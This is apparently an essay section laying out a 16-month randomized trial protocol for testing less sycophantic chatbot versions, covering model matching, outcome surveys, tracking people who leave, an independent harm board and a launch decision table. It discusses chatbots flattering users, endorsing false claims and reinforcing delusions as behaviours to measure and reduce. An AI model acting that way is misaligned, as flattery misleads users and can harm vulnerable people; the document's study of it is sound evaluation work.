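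### A protocol for a less sycophantic chatbot

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to agree with users less readily and wants to know what it would lose from the change and whether the change would help. It could test this on three groups of two million adults each. The first keeps the current model, the second gets a somewhat less sycophantic version, and the third gets a much less sycophantic one. Nobody gets a more sycophantic model than before, and all three versions have the same safeguards for people in crisis.

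The versions should come from the same model and differ only in the last stage of training. Before the test, the company checks that they differ on a sycophancy benchmark and match on maths, coding, refusals, warmth and answer length. If the less sycophantic versions were also colder, the test couldn't separate the effect of honesty from the effect of coldness.

The company assigns people rather than accounts to the three groups, and leaves out business accounts, where colleagues may share answers. It tells all users that it compares versions of its model and lets them decline before assignment, so that the groups can't differ in who declines. New users, who have no habits from the current model, join during the first three months. The company follows each person for 12 months from the day they join, then gives all three groups the middle version for a month, so the whole test lasts 16 months.

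Over that time the company will release new models. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months, so a frozen model would soon be out of date. The company should build each new model in all three versions, so that the test measures the effect of a lasting policy on sycophancy rather than the effect of one model. If this is too expensive, the company should end the test at the next major release and report a shorter result. It also shouldn't train any version on feedback from people in the test, because if people in one group praise flattery, all three versions could become more sycophantic.

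The main measure of cost is the share of days in months 10 to 12 on which people use the chatbot, with people who have left counted as zero. If use varies as much as in the earlier example, the test can detect a change of about 0.23%. The company also records paid subscriptions and computing costs.

Measuring the benefit takes more care. It is better to survey a random sample of users at fixed times than to pick some conversations and ask later whether the advice worked, because the versions may attract different conversations. For example, someone who wants approval for a bad plan may stop bringing such plans to a model that criticises them. The surveys cover the most important problem or decision each user faced in the past month, whether or not they used the chatbot for it. Users report how it turned out, whether they regret what they did and, if there was a quarrel, whether they made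 up. They also report their satisfaction with friends and family and their reliance on the chatbot.

People agree to the surveys before assignment and answer them at the start, after three months and after a year. If 45% respond each time, the company must invite about 40,000 people per group to get 18,000 answers. The company also runs automatic graders on the replies, with the version hidden, to count how often each version endorses false claims or reinforces delusions. The test is too small to show a difference in the rarest crises, so the company reviews those case by case.

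The surveys have to include people who stopped using the chatbot. Bauer, Said and Zangerle note in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, a report from a 2024 seminar, that companies seldom track people who leave for good because of bad recommendations. Here the company emails the people who left the chatbot to ask why they left and what they use instead, and pays a random sample of those who don't reply to take part by phone. Because each version may drive away different people, the company should compare everyone originally assigned to each group rather than only those who left.

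The final month, when everyone has the middle version, helps explain any difference in visits. If people who had the current model still come back more often, they have probably formed a habit. If the difference disappears at once, the flattery was probably what drew them. The result is harder to interpret if the chatbot remembers past conversations, because months of flattering replies may influence its new ones. The company can check for this by giving the middle version saved histories from each group and comparing how sycophantic its replies are.

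Before the test starts, the company registers its methods, its two main outcomes (days of use and how people's problems turned out), and the subgroups it will examine, such as heavy users and people who seek personal advice. Bauer and colleagues describe a journal format in which reviewers accept a study before anyone collects the data. Researchers then have to publish under the original plan, including any interim checks. For the chatbot, an independent board checks for harm after three and six months. If one version reinforces delusions at twice the rate of another, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, the board moves everyone using the more harmful version to the safer one.

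After a year, the company applies the following rule to the least sycophantic version and, if that version fails, to the middle one. "No worse" means that the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than two percentage points in the share of people whose problem turned out well.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Problems turn out no worse, and the interval rules out a 1% fall in days of use | Launch |
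| Problems turn out no worse, but days of use may have fallen by 1% or more | Launch only if people also report less regret or less reliance on the chatbot |
| Problems clearly turn out worse | Don't launch; find out which kinds of advice got worse |
| The surveys can't settle whether problems turn out worse | Survey more people before deciding |

The 1% limit is a business judgement, and another company might choose a different one. Managers should set it before they see any results, because otherwise they could decide that any loss was too large. A fall in visits during the first three months isn't a reason to end the test, since people may need longer to find out whether a more honest model gives them better advice.
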